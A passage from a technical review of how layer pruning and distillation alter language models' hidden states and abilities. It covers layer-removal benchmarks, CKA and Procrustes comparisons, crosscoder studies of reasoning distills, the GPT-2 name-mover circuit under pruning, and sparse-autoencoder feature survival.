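| MMLU | 4 | 64.4 | 57.0 | 61.4 | 64.7 | 41.4 | 54.5 |
| PIQA | 2 | 80.3 | 80.6 | 80.9 | 79.9 | 77.1 | 79.5 |
| WinoGrande | 2 | 57.2 | 58.1 | 56.8 | 58.1 | 57.5 | 57.2 |
| BoolQ | 2 | 77.9 | 81.2 | 78.6 | 81.0 | 78.0 | 77.8 |

Removing layer 17, just before the transition, does far more damage than removing layer 19, just after it. But removing layer 16, which also comes before the transition, does much less damage than removing layer 17. Removing layers 16 and 17 together lowers HellaSwag accuracy to 50.1%, and removing layers 18 and 19 together lowers it almost as much. The damage therefore depends on the particular layers and combinations removed, not only on which side of the transition they fall.

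The tests on which accuracy drops without layer 17 all have four options, while accuracy hardly changes on the three tests with two. Guessing can't explain the PIQA result, since accuracy stays near 80% and chance is 50%. If layer 17 were essential for forming decisions in general, accuracy on PIQA and BoolQ should have dropped too. The layer may instead help the model choose among more options, or match an answer to its letter.

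Some evidence supports such a specialised role. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed single layers from the closely related Llama 3.1 8B. When they scored HellaSwag by the likelihood of each option, removing middle or late layers made almost no difference. This suggests that the loss without layer 17 has more to do with how the model gives its answer than with common sense. The explanation is still uncertain, because they also found the damage concentrated in the earliest layers when they scored MMLU options by likelihood.

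Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2024), in *Listening to the Wise Few*, identified attention heads that could play this role. An attention head compares a query vector from the current token with a key vector from each earlier token. For each option i, they calculated

score_i = q_last · k_i

where q_last is the query at the end of the prompt and k_i is the key at the end of that option's line. Choosing the option with the highest score from one middle-layer head beat the model's own answers by up to 27.4 percentage points on HellaSwag. Setting the outputs of such heads to zero reduced multiple-choice accuracy to near chance. If layer 17 contains one of these heads, removing it could spoil the choice without removing the knowledge behind it. Removing only that head, and then the rest of the layer without it, would test this.

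### Noise and fine-tuning

Shi and colleagues also added random noise to the hidden states, scaled to each layer's standard deviation. Before the transition, noise with 2% of the layer's variance clearly reduced the decision margin. After it, the margin stayed stable under much stronger noise, such as 10% in Qwen3-4B.

They interpret this as evidence that the early layers are a fragile stage of decision-making. But noise added early passes through more layers, each of which can amplify it, so the model would probably be more sensitive to early noise even without a transition. A sudden change in sensitivity at layer 18 would be better evidence than a difference between early and late layers.

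The scaling can also make a small percentage of noise large relative to most coordinates. Suppose four of 4,096 coordinates equal 100 and the rest are 1 or −1. Those four values raise the variance to about 10.8. Noise with 2% of that variance has a standard deviation of 0.46, almost half the size of an ordinary coordinate. Belrose and colleagues found that such outliers are unevenly distributed across layers, so the same percentage of noise could do more damage in one layer than in another.

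Fine-tuning increased the margin in versions of Llama3-8B missing 12, 13 or 14 of the original 32 layers, but only the one missing 12 partly recovered the transition. Shi and colleagues conclude that the other two no longer had enough layers to form a decision.

Nvidia's Minitron-Depth has only 16 of Llama 3.1 8B's 32 layers, yet it kept most of the original's MMLU accuracy after distillation on about 94 billion tokens. Sixteen layers are therefore enough to choose among MMLU's four options, given enough training. Arithmetic was harder to restore. Shrestha and colleagues fine-tuned the model further on answers generated by a larger model, and it still scored only 23.9% on GSM8K, about half the comparison model's score.

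How well a pruned model recovers also depends on the training data. After removing a quarter of Llama 3.1 8B's layers, Shrestha and colleagues fine-tuned it on answers written by the unpruned model. It kept 91.4% of its score on classification tests, 25.9 points more than after training on the original answers to the same prompts. Full fine-tuning on the unpruned model's GSM8K solutions raised a pruned Llama's accuracy on that test from 0.9% to 51.5%, compared with 79.3% before pruning. If a model doesn't recover after one round of fine-tuning, that is therefore weak evidence that it can't.

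The benchmark results from Shi and colleagues also suggest that some of their training runs went badly. When ShortGPT chose which layers to remove, fine-tuned Llama3-8B scored 31.2% on MMLU with an eighth of its layers removed but 59.8% with nearly a third removed. Removing more layers is unlikely to have caused that improvement.

### Whether the transition predicts collapse

If collapse begins when pruning reaches the layers before the transition, the depth of the transition should predict how many layers a model can lose. This prediction can be checked against the removal records for ARC-Challenge.

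| Model | Transition | Layers removed before pruning went below the transition | Next layer removed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 18 | 11 | 17 | Collapsed |
| Llama2-7B | 19 | 11 | 14 | Collapsed |
| Qwen3-4B | 30 | 3 | 2 | Still working |

The two Llama models fit the prediction. Qwen3-4B does not, because it did not collapse when it lost layer 2, which is far below its transition. It had collapsed by the time it lost 11 layers, eight of them from below the transition. Removing layers below the transition therefore does not always cause immediate collapse.

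Shi and colleagues report a correlation of −0.96 (p < 0.001) between the transition layer and the share of layers at which performance collapsed. Each data point is a model-task pair, but points from the same model are not independent, and there are only three models. The two Llamas have nearly the same transition and collapse at a similar point. If both collapse at 37.5% and the third model, Qwen, at any lower percentage, the correlation across the three models is about −0.997. Any other property that separates Qwen from the Llamas, such as its training data, size or number of layers, could produce a similarly strong correlation.

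The greedy method also leaves part of the Decisive Phase untested, because it never removed the last three layers of Llama3-8B or Qwen3-4B, or the last two of Llama2-7B. These layers come after the transition, but the ShortGPT experiments showed that the final layer can be very important. The paper's plain-language summary recommends protecting the early steps that prepare a decision. Cutting the final layers instead would follow that advice but could still ruin a model.

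A single transition depth can't describe an answer of several tokens, because the model chooses each token in a separate step. Gupta and colleagues used the tuned lens to study correct three-token answers to factual questions in Pythia-6.9B. On average, the first token reached the top rank at around layer 27, the second at layer 20 and the third at layer 12. Late layers matter more when a model writes out its reasoning. Song and colleagues found that removing layer 35, the last layer of Qwen3-8B, sharply reduced its GSM8K accuracy.

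A better test would change the transition depth within one model. Wiegreffe and colleagues did this in Olmo 7B Instruct by labelling the options Q, Z, R and X instead of A, B, C and D, which moved the layer at which patching settled the answer from 24 to 29. If a late transition makes a model fragile, Olmo should tolerate losing fewer late layers with the unusual letters than with the usual ones. The weights and questions would be identical, so differences between models could not explain the result. Researchers would need to locate both transitions by patching before removing any layers, and then repeat the experiment in many models.

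The test should also separate choosing a letter from producing the answer. Wiegreffe and colleagues used questions such as "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?", which every model they tested answered perfectly when writing the colour. Asking a pruned model to write the colour, and then to select it from two or four options, would show which step had failed. If Llama3-8B without layer 17 could still write "yellow" but chose the wrong letter only when there were four options, the layer would have a much narrower role than forming decisions.

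## How the hidden states of distilled models differ

A pruned model begins as a copy of the dense model, so if it lacks an ability that the dense model has, pruning removed it. A distilled student's missing abilities are harder to explain, because the student has its own weights, its hidden states often have fewer dimensions than the teacher's, and it may never have had the ability. The best comparison is with a model of the same size trained without the teacher, but studies of hidden states rarely include one. Comparisons with the teacher show that a student can lack an ability even when its hidden states are very similar to the teacher's. Training students to match a teacher's geometry has brought modest gains, but it's unclear whether the geometry itself caused them.

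### Comparing a student with the right model

Let T be the teacher's score on a test, S the student's, and C the score of an equally large model trained without the teacher. Then

T − S = (T − C) − (S − C)

The first bracket is the cost of being smaller, and the second is what the teacher's guidance adds.

In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) trained controls of this kind for Llama-style models of 0.7 to 8 billion parameters. Each student and its control processed the same text in the same order from the same random seed, but the student also learned to match a teacher's output probabilities. Over 15 benchmarks, an 8-billion-parameter teacher averaged 43.7% and a 1.7-billion-parameter control averaged 40.1%. The student of that size scored 3.2% higher than the control in relative terms, or roughly 41.4%. It was therefore about 2.3 points worse than its teacher, but distillation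 didn't cause that gap, because the control, which had no teacher, was 3.6 points worse.

The same reasoning applies to hidden states. If a student and the control both have a CKA of 0.8 with the teacher, distillation has not brought the student's hidden states any closer to the teacher's. Lu and Liu measured perplexity and accuracy, but not hidden states.

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) offers a rougher control for probes by comparing Llama 3.2 1B, which Meta made by pruning and distillation, with TinyLlama 1.1B, which had no teacher. The two models have the same architecture and nearly the same size, and probes for truth reached the same best score, 0.831, in both. Someone who compared Llama 3.2 1B only with its teacher could easily have credited distillation with whatever the probe found. But Llama 3.2 1B and TinyLlama also learned from different text, so the equal scores could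 result from two effects that cancel out.

A smaller student may also do worse because of its training rather than its size. In *What is Lost in Knowledge Distillation?*, Mohanty, Roosta and Passban (2023) distilled RoBERTa, a 12-layer relative of BERT, into students that each differed from it in one or two respects. The table gives scores for deciding whether one sentence follows from another (RTE), judging whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA), and recognising the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2).

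| Model | Parameters | RTE | CoLA | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 124 million | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.95 |
| 6 layers | 82 million | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| 3 layers | 61 million | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.91 |
| Half the width | 41 million | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| 8 attention heads instead of 12 | 124 million | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| 4 attention heads | 124 million | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.92 |

The students with fewer heads are as large as the teacher, yet they lost more on RTE and CoLA than the student with half the layers. The number of heads is unlikely to be the reason, because going from eight to four changed nothing. Distillation probably failed to pass on everything the teacher had learned, which may also explain part of the loss in the smaller students. In the width sweep by Chen and colleagues, however, the full-width student outscored its teacher. RTE has only 276 test questions here, so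 differences of a few points on it mean little.

### Losses that act on hidden states

DistilBERT was one of the first distilled language models to use a hidden-state loss. In *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*, Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019) kept BERT's width but halved its depth, and initialized the student with every other layer of BERT. They then trained the student to match the teacher's output probabilities, predict masked words, and produce hidden states that point in the same direction as the teacher's, with a separate loss for each. The direction loss uses cosine similarity, so the two models' vectors must have the same number of dimensions. According to *LEAF* (2025), the original paper doesn't specify which layers this loss compares, and the public code appears to compare only the last.

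DistilBERT scored 77.0 on GLUE, a collection of nine language tests, which is 97% of BERT's 79.5. The losses were uneven. Sentiment accuracy fell from 92.7% to 91.3%, while RTE accuracy fell from 69.3% to 59.9%. RTE questions have two possible answers, so DistilBERT lost about half of BERT's advantage over guessing.

Sanh and colleagues also retrained the student without individual parts of the method.

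| Change to the training | Effect on the GLUE average |
|---|---|
| No masked-word loss | −0.31 |
| No hidden-state loss | −1.46 |
| No output-matching loss | −2.96 |
| Random starting weights instead of BERT's layers | −3.69 |

The hidden-state loss helped, but starting the student from the teacher's weights helped more than twice as much. The copied weights also complicate any later comparison, since they may be why the student's hidden states resemble the teacher's. Averages can't show which ability the hidden-state loss improved.

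Later methods removed the requirement for equal widths. *Knowledge Distillation Through Geometry-Aware Representational Alignment* (Bhattarai, Amjad and colleagues, 2025) describes TinyBERT as training a linear map alongside the student and also matching attention matrices. Muralidharan and colleagues later trained a linear map in the same way. A Spanish question-answering model in *Language Model Knowledge Distillation for Efficient Question Answering in Spanish* (2023) follows TinyBERT's method and learns from every third layer of its teacher. MiniLMv2 matches attention across all heads. An attention matrix has one row and one column per token, so its size doesn't depend on the model's width.

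Distillation can also train the student to match how the teacher's hidden states relate to one another. *Distilling Linguistic Context for Language Model Compression* (2021) reports that six-layer BERT students trained this way beat those trained with TinyBERT's method, which matches individual vectors, on every GLUE task except RTE. Its baselines included an appropriate control, a six-layer BERT trained without distillation.

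Probing DistilBERT layer by layer would show more than its average GLUE score does. DistilBERT has the same width as BERT and started from BERT's weights, so researchers can apply probes trained on BERT to it without retraining them or adding a linear map. They would still have to decide which of BERT's 12 layers to pair with each of DistilBERT's six, and that choice can change the result.

### Similar hidden states, different abilities

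Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *What Survives Distillation?*, compared GPT-2 with DistilGPT-2, which also keeps the teacher's width and half its layers. They computed CKA on 1,000 short stories, averaging the hidden states over each story. They paired the layers in two ways, by layer number and by relative depth.

| Pairing | Mean CKA | CKA of late layers |
|---|---|---|
| Same layer number | 0.752 | 0.314 |
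| Same relative depth | 0.921 | 0.790 |

Pairing layers by relative depth makes more sense than pairing them by number, because the student has to finish in six layers what the teacher does in 12. Logit-lens results support this. When Faumi and Sumanathilaka paired layers by number and divided the student's accuracy by the teacher's, the ratio reached 3.95. The student was therefore more accurate at that layer, although they write that it did worse at every layer. Its lead is unsurprising, since that layer is next to last in the student but less than halfway through the teacher.

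They also tested GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 on two tasks. The first has prompts such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a drink to", where the right answer is the name that occurs only once. GPT-2 was right 94.8% of the time and DistilGPT-2 only 35.2%, which is worse than choosing between the names at random. The second has prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the next two digits should be greater than 32. GPT-2 was right 94.0% of the time and DistilGPT-2 87.3%.

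A mean CKA of 0.921 can't explain why one ability is missing and the other is nearly intact. The score is an average over all the tokens of ordinary stories, and Shi and colleagues found that such averages can hide damage at the positions where the model answers. A fairer test of CKA would compute it at the last token of the two kinds of prompt.

It's also unclear whether distillation caused any loss, because Faumi and Sumanathilaka didn't test a six-layer model trained without a teacher. If such a model failed the name task just as badly, depth or training would be the cause. If it succeeded, that would suggest that distillation or the choice of starting layers caused the failure.

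### Distilled models as large as their bases

The models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 are no smaller than their base models, so comparing each with its base can show what it gained from training on a stronger model's reasoning, but not the effects of compression.

Baek and Tegmark (2025), in *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, used a crosscoder to compare three of the Qwen versions, with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, with their bases. A crosscoder is a network that reconstructs the hidden states of two models from one list of features. Each feature has a direction in the base model and another in the distilled model. If r is the length of the distilled model's direction divided by the length of the base model's, the score

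r / (1 + r)

is 0.5 for a feature that both models use equally, and close to 1 for a feature found only in the distilled model.

Most of the 32,768 features scored about 0.5. The highest-scoring ones included features for doubting a previous step, often with the word "Wait", and for checking a result. Removing features associated with words like these lowered the words' logits in the distilled model and left them almost unchanged in the base model. The drop in the distilled model is evidence that it uses these features. The contrast with the base model is weaker evidence, because Baek and Tegmark removed only features that were already stronger in the distilled model.

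The average score was highest at 14 billion parameters, and the researchers take this as a sign that larger distilled models may have more features of their own. But the score can also rise because the distilled model's hidden states are longer overall. If they were all 20% longer, every shared feature would score 0.55 unless the researchers rescaled the states first.

They also tested whether the models arrange related words in parallelograms. In the analogy "man is to woman as king is to queen", the step from man to woman should equal the step from king to queen. The parallelogram loss measures how far the four hidden states are from this arrangement:

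loss = ‖man − woman − king + queen‖ / √(‖man‖² + ‖woman‖² + ‖king‖² + ‖queen‖²)

Suppose the first coordinate encodes royalty and the second gender.

| Man | Woman | King | Queen | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, −1) | (3, 1) | (3, −1) | 0 |
| (1, 1) | (1, −1) | (3, 1) | (3, 0) | 0.21 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (3, 0) | (3, 0) | 0 |

The first row is a perfect parallelogram, so its loss is zero. In the second row, queen has moved out of place. Four vectors at right angles to one another, with no shared structure, would have a loss of 1. In the third row, the model no longer distinguishes man from woman at all, yet its loss is also zero. A model can therefore improve its score by losing information, so the test should be paired with a probe to confirm that the distinction still exists.

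Baek and Tegmark took hidden states from halfway through each model, reduced them to 20 principal components, and used many kinds of word pairs. At 1.5 billion parameters, the base model mostly had the lower loss, but at 14 billion the distilled model had the lower loss for every kind of pair. They conclude that larger distilled models develop better-structured representations, which leads to better performance. Baek and Tegmark tested only three sizes, which is too few to establish this, and did not change the structure to see whether performance changed too. The models also differ in more than size, since the 7-billion-parameter version started from a Qwen model specialised in mathematics and the 14-billion-parameter version from a general one.

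Fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's answers can also change the geometry substantially with little effect on a probe's performance. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four base models to separate unsafe requests from safe ones with similar wording, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" In the distilled models, the direction from the average safe request to the average unsafe one turned by 30.5 to 35.1 degrees. The probes still worked without retraining, and their AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.010.

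If rotation were the only change, and both groups were equally spread in every direction, a probe would keep a share of its separation equal to the cosine of the angle, or 82% to 86%. The probes kept 88% to 98%, which suggests that some of the rotation was in directions they didn't use. Directions for unrelated labels, such as whether a request began with "How", mostly turned by similar amounts.

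AUROC measures only whether unsafe requests score higher than safe ones, so it can stay the same when all the scores shift. On another set of prompts, the base models' probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous. They flagged 38% to 68% when applied to the distilled models at the same threshold. The probes could still rank requests, but the base models' threshold no longer suited the distilled models' hidden states.

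### Geometry as a training target

Bhattarai and colleagues argue that CKA is a poor training target because a student can satisfy it without reproducing the teacher's geometry. Their proof starts with a student whose features have exactly the same dot products as the teacher's. It then changes each of the teacher's dot products k to

(1 − ε)k + ε

for a small ε. CKA falls by at most ε, while the total difference between the two sets of dot products can grow with the number of features.

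The change is less harmful than it sounds. Shrinking every vector by the same factor and then adding the same vector to each can produce it. A retrained probe would separate the features as well as before, and standard CKA, which centres the data first, is designed to be unaffected by such a change.

A stronger objection is that low-variance features barely affect CKA, so training a student on CKA alone would provide almost no signal for learning them. Procrustes distance, which Bhattarai and colleagues recommend instead, would provide a stronger signal, but still a weak one.

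They also show that a learned linear map can hide differences in geometry. A student could encode number at a hundredth of the teacher's scale, and the map could multiply it by 100, making the loss zero even though the geometry differed. But the student's later layers could do the same multiplication, so the difference need not cause the student to lose an ability.

To measure the benefit, they distilled a BERT-large model fine-tuned for each test into a smaller BERT. The table shows results for matching one middle layer. In MRPC, the model judges whether two sentences mean the same thing.

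| What the student learned from | CoLA | RTE | MRPC accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 51.0 | 61.7 | 81.6 |
| Labels and teacher's outputs | 51.5 | 63.9 | 81.3 |
| Labels, outputs and CKA | 52.0 | 64.6 | 81.3 |
| Labels, outputs and Procrustes | 55.0 | 65.7 | 83.5 |
| Outputs and CKA | 52.0 | 64.6 | 81.1 |
| Outputs and Procrustes | 51.0 | 63.4 | 79.1 |
| Procrustes only | 11.9 | 56.3 | 68.3 |

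With labels, Procrustes beat CKA on all three tests. The gain was largest for judging grammar, and the 1.1-point gain on RTE amounts to about three questions. Without labels, CKA did better on all three tests. If closer geometry were generally useful, Procrustes should have helped in both cases.

The last row is weak evidence about geometry, even though Bhattarai and colleagues call matching hidden states alone "disastrous". A loss on a middle layer does not train the layers above it or the classifier that produces the answer, so the student was unlikely to do well.

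Matching all layers raised the CoLA score to 56.0, compared with 51.3 for DistilBERT. That comparison gives the new method an advantage, because the DistilBERT figure is from 2019 and used a smaller teacher, BERT-base. MiniLMv2 did slightly better on RTE, at 69.2 against 68.2.

To test longer answers, Bhattarai and colleagues distilled a 13-billion-parameter OPT model into a 1.3-billion-parameter one and scored its responses to instructions by their overlap with reference answers. Procrustes beat CKA by only 0.02 to 0.11 points on a 100-point scale. Both beat earlier methods that matched outputs by up to about 2 points.

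The best evidence that hidden-state geometry affects a specific ability comes from grammatical judgement in BERT, but those experiments compare training losses rather than the geometry of the trained students. A hidden-state loss could also help by keeping the student from overfitting a small dataset. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to measure how close each trained student's hidden states are to its teacher's and check whether the closest students do best on the same test.

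A student can also benefit from its teacher's hidden states without copying their geometry. *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026) trains a small nonlinear probe on the teacher's hidden states, then trains the student on the probe's answers. In one comparison, this student reached 29.4% accuracy, against 26.6% for one trained on the teacher's outputs. The probe had the advantage of learning from correct answers, but when the teacher was also fine-tuned on correct answers, the student trained on its outputs reached only 27.8%, so the labels probably don't explain the whole gain.

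### Training towards an ideal shape

In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) trained a model on geometry without a teacher. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What month is four months after June?" Earlier work had found that the model represents the numbers in such questions partly as positions on circles. On a circle with a period of 10, for example, 4 and 14 share a position.

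Todd and colleagues added a small set of trainable weights and rewarded the model only for moving its hidden states at layer 18 towards evenly spaced points on these circles, not for giving the correct month. Accuracy rose from 36.3% to 73.3%, slightly above the 71.9% they got by training on the answers.

This can be reconciled with the failure of hidden-state matching in BERT, because the two models started in different positions. Llama could answer the easier questions, so its later layers could already turn the hidden states into a month, whereas the BERT student's classifier was still untrained.

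A further test complicates the geometric explanation of this result. Todd and colleagues copied the improved circle positions into the original model and left everything else unchanged. Accuracy rose only to 37.3%, no better than after copying a random subspace of the same size. Copying the 16 directions in which the two models differed most recovered most of the gain. Training on the circles had therefore also changed other directions, and those changes contributed more to the gain. A geometric loss can thus improve an ability even when the geometry it targets does not cause the improvement.

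In a second task, the model had to break lines of text at a fixed width. Training on geometry reduced its average error from 13.5 to 7.3 characters, while training on the answers reduced it to 4.6. Geometry was a useful training signal in both tasks, but only because earlier research had identified a shape connected to each ability. Researchers have not found such a shape for most abilities that compressed models lose.

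### When a stronger teacher makes a worse student

If students fail because they can't reproduce a teacher's geometry, a much larger teacher might be harder to learn from. There is some evidence of a capacity gap, in which a stronger teacher produces a worse student, but the effect varies with the task and the teacher's training.

In Lu and Liu's experiments, more capable teachers usually helped more, up to a point. The next table shows how much four teachers improved the 1.7-billion-parameter student relative to its control.

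| Teacher's parameters | Teacher's training text | Gain in accuracy | Gain in perplexity on unfamiliar text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 300 billion tokens | 4.3% | 7.6% |
| 8 billion | 30 billion tokens | 4.3% | 5.4% |
| 8 billion | 100 billion tokens | 3.2% | 8.9% |
| 8 billion | 300 billion tokens | 2.8% | 7.2% |

The differences in accuracy may be noise. Two 3.8-billion-parameter models with the same amount of training but different random seeds scored 42.9% and 42.2%, a relative difference of 1.7%. The fall in the perplexity gain from 8.9% to 7.2% is more convincing, because perplexity varied less between seeds. Lu and Liu chose the best balance between the two training losses for each teacher and each type of test, which makes all the gains look somewhat better.

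Width can't explain this decline, because the 8-billion-parameter teacher's hidden states were equally wide after 100 and 300 billion tokens, and the student didn't change either. The teacher's predictions must have become less useful to the student in some way.

In *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on weaker and stronger teachers' written solutions to mathematics problems, as earlier studies of the capacity gap had done. In most cases, the student performed worse than before distillation. Earlier comparisons had omitted the student's starting score, so they often measured which teacher harmed the student less.

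Kajitsuka and colleagues then chose 15 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard on which teachers far outperformed students. They looked for tasks where the weaker teacher produced better small students but lost this advantage with larger ones. This pattern appeared in 8 of the 11 tasks on which distillation helped when the teachers differed in size, but in only 2 of 10 when they differed in the length of their reasoning. They conclude that the pattern does not consistently dominate. Most results come from single runs on small test sets, and the pattern did not hold up reliably in any of the four tasks they repeated with three seeds.

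When one teacher was much better than the other at a task, such as sorting words, its students did at least as well as the other's. This advantage came mainly from the stronger teacher solving more problems correctly, which gave its students more solutions to learn from. When Kajitsuka and colleagues kept only the problems that both teachers had solved, students generally did worse.

The same teacher and student can therefore show a capacity gap on one task but not on another, even though their widths and depths stay the same. A geometric explanation would have to predict which tasks the student will perform worse on when it learns from the stronger teacher.

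## Tracing the damage through circuits and features

Probes and similarity scores describe a model's hidden states, but they can't show which attention heads and neurons produced an answer. For a few simple tasks, researchers know the circuit and can check what pruning does to it. In GPT-2, one kind of pruning removes the circuit's heads, while another leaves them all in place but shifts their output towards the wrong answer. A single similarity score doesn't distinguish these failures. The best test of a geometric explanation would be to copy hidden states from the dense model into the pruned one and see whether the lost ability returns. Researchers have run this test on quantized models, but only similar tests on pruned language models.

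### Following one sentence through GPT-2

GPT-2, unlike DistilGPT-2, usually completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" correctly with "Mary". In 2022, Wang and colleagues identified 26 attention heads that account for most of this behavior. Early heads detect that "John" occurs twice, and inhibition heads use this information to reduce later heads' attention to "John". Name mover heads in layers 9 and 10 then attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output. Negative name movers lower the score of the same name, and backup name movers take over if the main ones fail.

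The final hidden state is the sum of what every component has added, so Mary's lead over John is also a sum:

z_Mary − z_John = Σ (w_Mary − w_John) · c_i / s

Here c_i is the vector that component i adds, w_Mary and w_John are rows of the output head, and s is the scale of the final normalisation, which researchers hold fixed. Calculating each term separately is called direct logit attribution. On average over such sentences, GPT-2's name movers contribute +3.58, its backup name movers +0.43, its inhibition heads +0.38 and its negative name movers −2.09. Together they account for 2.29 of Mary's total lead of 2.94.

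Direct logit attribution misses heads that work through other heads. The heads that detect the repeated name contribute only about −0.04 directly, although the name movers depend on them. Activation patching can reveal such indirect effects. Researchers run the model on an altered sentence in which, say, Anna gives the drink, so that no name repeats, and copy one head's output from that run into the run on the original sentence. If Mary's lead shrinks, the head's original output helped produce that lead, either directly or through later layers.

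### Missing heads and misdirected heads

In *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) made twelve pruned versions of GPT-2 without retraining them. For each version, they removed 30%, 50% or 70% of either the attention heads or the feedforward neurons, chosen by weight magnitude or at random. The unpruned model chose the right name 94.8% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. It scored 94.0% on the greater-than task, where the right answer is any year later than the one in the prompt.

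| What they removed | CKA with dense model | CKA, layers 8–11 | Name task | Greater-than task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of heads, by magnitude | 0.941 | 0.848 | 51.4% | 66.1% |
| 50% of heads, by magnitude | 0.917 | 0.773 | 45.7% | 53.5% |
| 70% of heads, by magnitude | 0.851 | 0.608 | 47.9% | 17.7% |
| 30% of heads, at random | 0.801 | 0.648 | 36.4% | 49.9% |
| 50% of heads, at random | 0.817 | 0.647 | 31.0% | 1.0% |
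| 70% of heads, at random | 0.705 | 0.333 | 41.6% | 8.2% |
| 30% of neurons, by magnitude | 0.698 | 0.508 | 17.7% | 0.2% |
| 50% of neurons, by magnitude | 0.577 | 0.366 | 33.7% | 0.0% |
| 70% of neurons, by magnitude | 0.500 | 0.267 | 42.2% | 0.0% |
| 30% of neurons, at random | 0.825 | 0.553 | 35.6% | 33.8% |
| 50% of neurons, at random | 0.791 | 0.520 | 38.2% | 0.0% |
| 70% of neurons, at random | 0.646 | 0.260 | 47.9% | 0.0% |

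Removing heads by magnitude deleted the circuit. The name movers have small weights, so they were among the first removed. With half the heads gone, the name movers, negative name movers and backup name movers contributed exactly zero, and the model performed close to chance.

Removing 30% of the neurons by magnitude left all 26 heads in place, but the model chose the right name only 17.7% of the time. The name movers' contribution changed from +3.58 to −1.10. Two of the most important name movers now gave 60% to 65% of their attention to John and only 5% to 12% to Mary. They still copied a name, but the wrong one. Removing more neurons brought accuracy back towards 50%, because the preference for John weakened too.

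Faumi and Sumanathilaka describe the negative name movers as another source of harm in this model, but their figures suggest the opposite. The contribution of these heads changed from −2.09 to about +0.48, which favours Mary, as one would expect if they now suppressed John's name instead of hers.

The misdirected heads don't account for the whole error, either. The four groups of heads together contributed 1.05 of John's total lead of 2.48, so more than half of the lead must have come from components outside these groups.

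Faumi and Sumanathilaka argue that the missing neurons had supplied the information the heads need to find the right name. The heads themselves were untouched, so the cause probably does lie in their input. But the paper is inconsistent about which neurons were missing. Its results section attributes the damage to the loss of the largest neurons, while its method section describes removing those with the smallest weights.

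If the method section is correct, losing the smallest neurons did more harm than losing random ones, which needs explaining. One possible explanation is that Faumi and Sumanathilaka ranked neurons across the whole model, so a layer with small weights could lose most of its neurons, whereas random pruning took the same share from every layer. Results from a sparse autoencoder trained on the dense model give some support for this. Its relative error in reconstructing the hidden states at layer 1 rose from 0.44 to 156 after magnitude pruning, but only to 0.69 after random pruning.

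### What CKA detected

Across all twelve versions, the rank correlation between CKA and accuracy on the name task was only 0.34. After magnitude pruning removed 30% of heads, CKA was still 0.941, but the model had completely lost the ability to do the task. The version with the worst accuracy had a CKA of 0.698, while a version with a CKA of 0.500 scored 42.2%.

That correlation is a slightly unfair test of CKA. None of the twelve versions could do the task, so a score of 42.2% doesn't reflect more remaining ability than 17.7%. The model that scored 17.7% could still tell the two names apart, since reversing its choices would make it right 82.3% of the time. But CKA failed to show that the ability was gone at 0.941, and that one model was guessing while another consistently chose John.

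On the greater-than task, the rank correlation between CKA and accuracy is 0.87. GPT-2 solves this task mainly in its feedforward blocks, and some of the pruned versions could still do it, so there was some remaining ability for CKA to correlate with. But one score for the whole model can't predict accuracy on both tasks, since the version with a CKA of 0.941 kept about two thirds of its accuracy on one and was reduced to guessing on the other.

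CKA did roughly show the depth at which the damage appeared. It was at least 0.900 in layers 0 to 3 in every version, and never above 0.848 in layers 8 to 11. The name movers are in those late layers, and the logit lens showed no clear loss of accuracy before layer 6 in any version. However, a hidden state contains everything that earlier layers have added, so damage from the early layers can accumulate and show up late. In the model that preferred John, for example, pruning had not touched the late heads.

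Perplexity was also misleading. The model that preferred John had a perplexity of 75 on short stories. The version with 30% of its heads removed at random had a perplexity of 140, but its average preference for the wrong name was much weaker.

These results come from one 117-million-parameter model. Faumi and Sumanathilaka built the 300 name sentences from 15 templates and used one random seed, so each random version was drawn only once. Larger models have more heads that can substitute for one another, and retraining might repair either kind of failure.

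### Which features survive pruning

Researchers have identified complete circuits for only a few tasks. Sparse autoencoders offer a broader view, because they break any hidden state h into a list of features f:

f = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

The function σ sets most features to zero. Training makes the rebuilt state ĥ as close to h as possible while keeping only a few features active at a time. Each feature has its own direction, a column of W_dec, and may respond to something recognisable, such as names or dates. One autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B uses 16,384 features to represent hidden states of 2,304 numbers.

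*How Pruning Reshapes Features* trained separate autoencoders on dense and pruned models. It counted a feature of the dense model as surviving if its direction and one in the pruned model's autoencoder were each other's closest match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In Llama 3.2 1B at 50% sparsity, 71% of features survived pruning with Wanda, compared with 51% under magnitude pruning. In Gemma 3 1B, only 31% survived Wanda at the same sparsity.

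Rarely active features survived much better than common ones. In Llama under Wanda, 91% of the rarest fifth survived, compared with 23% of the most common fifth. The researchers suggest that common features are easier to disrupt because they depend on weights that many features share. This looks like the reverse of Wang and Bagci's finding that facts with rare answers are lost first, although a rarely active feature need not correspond to a rare fact.

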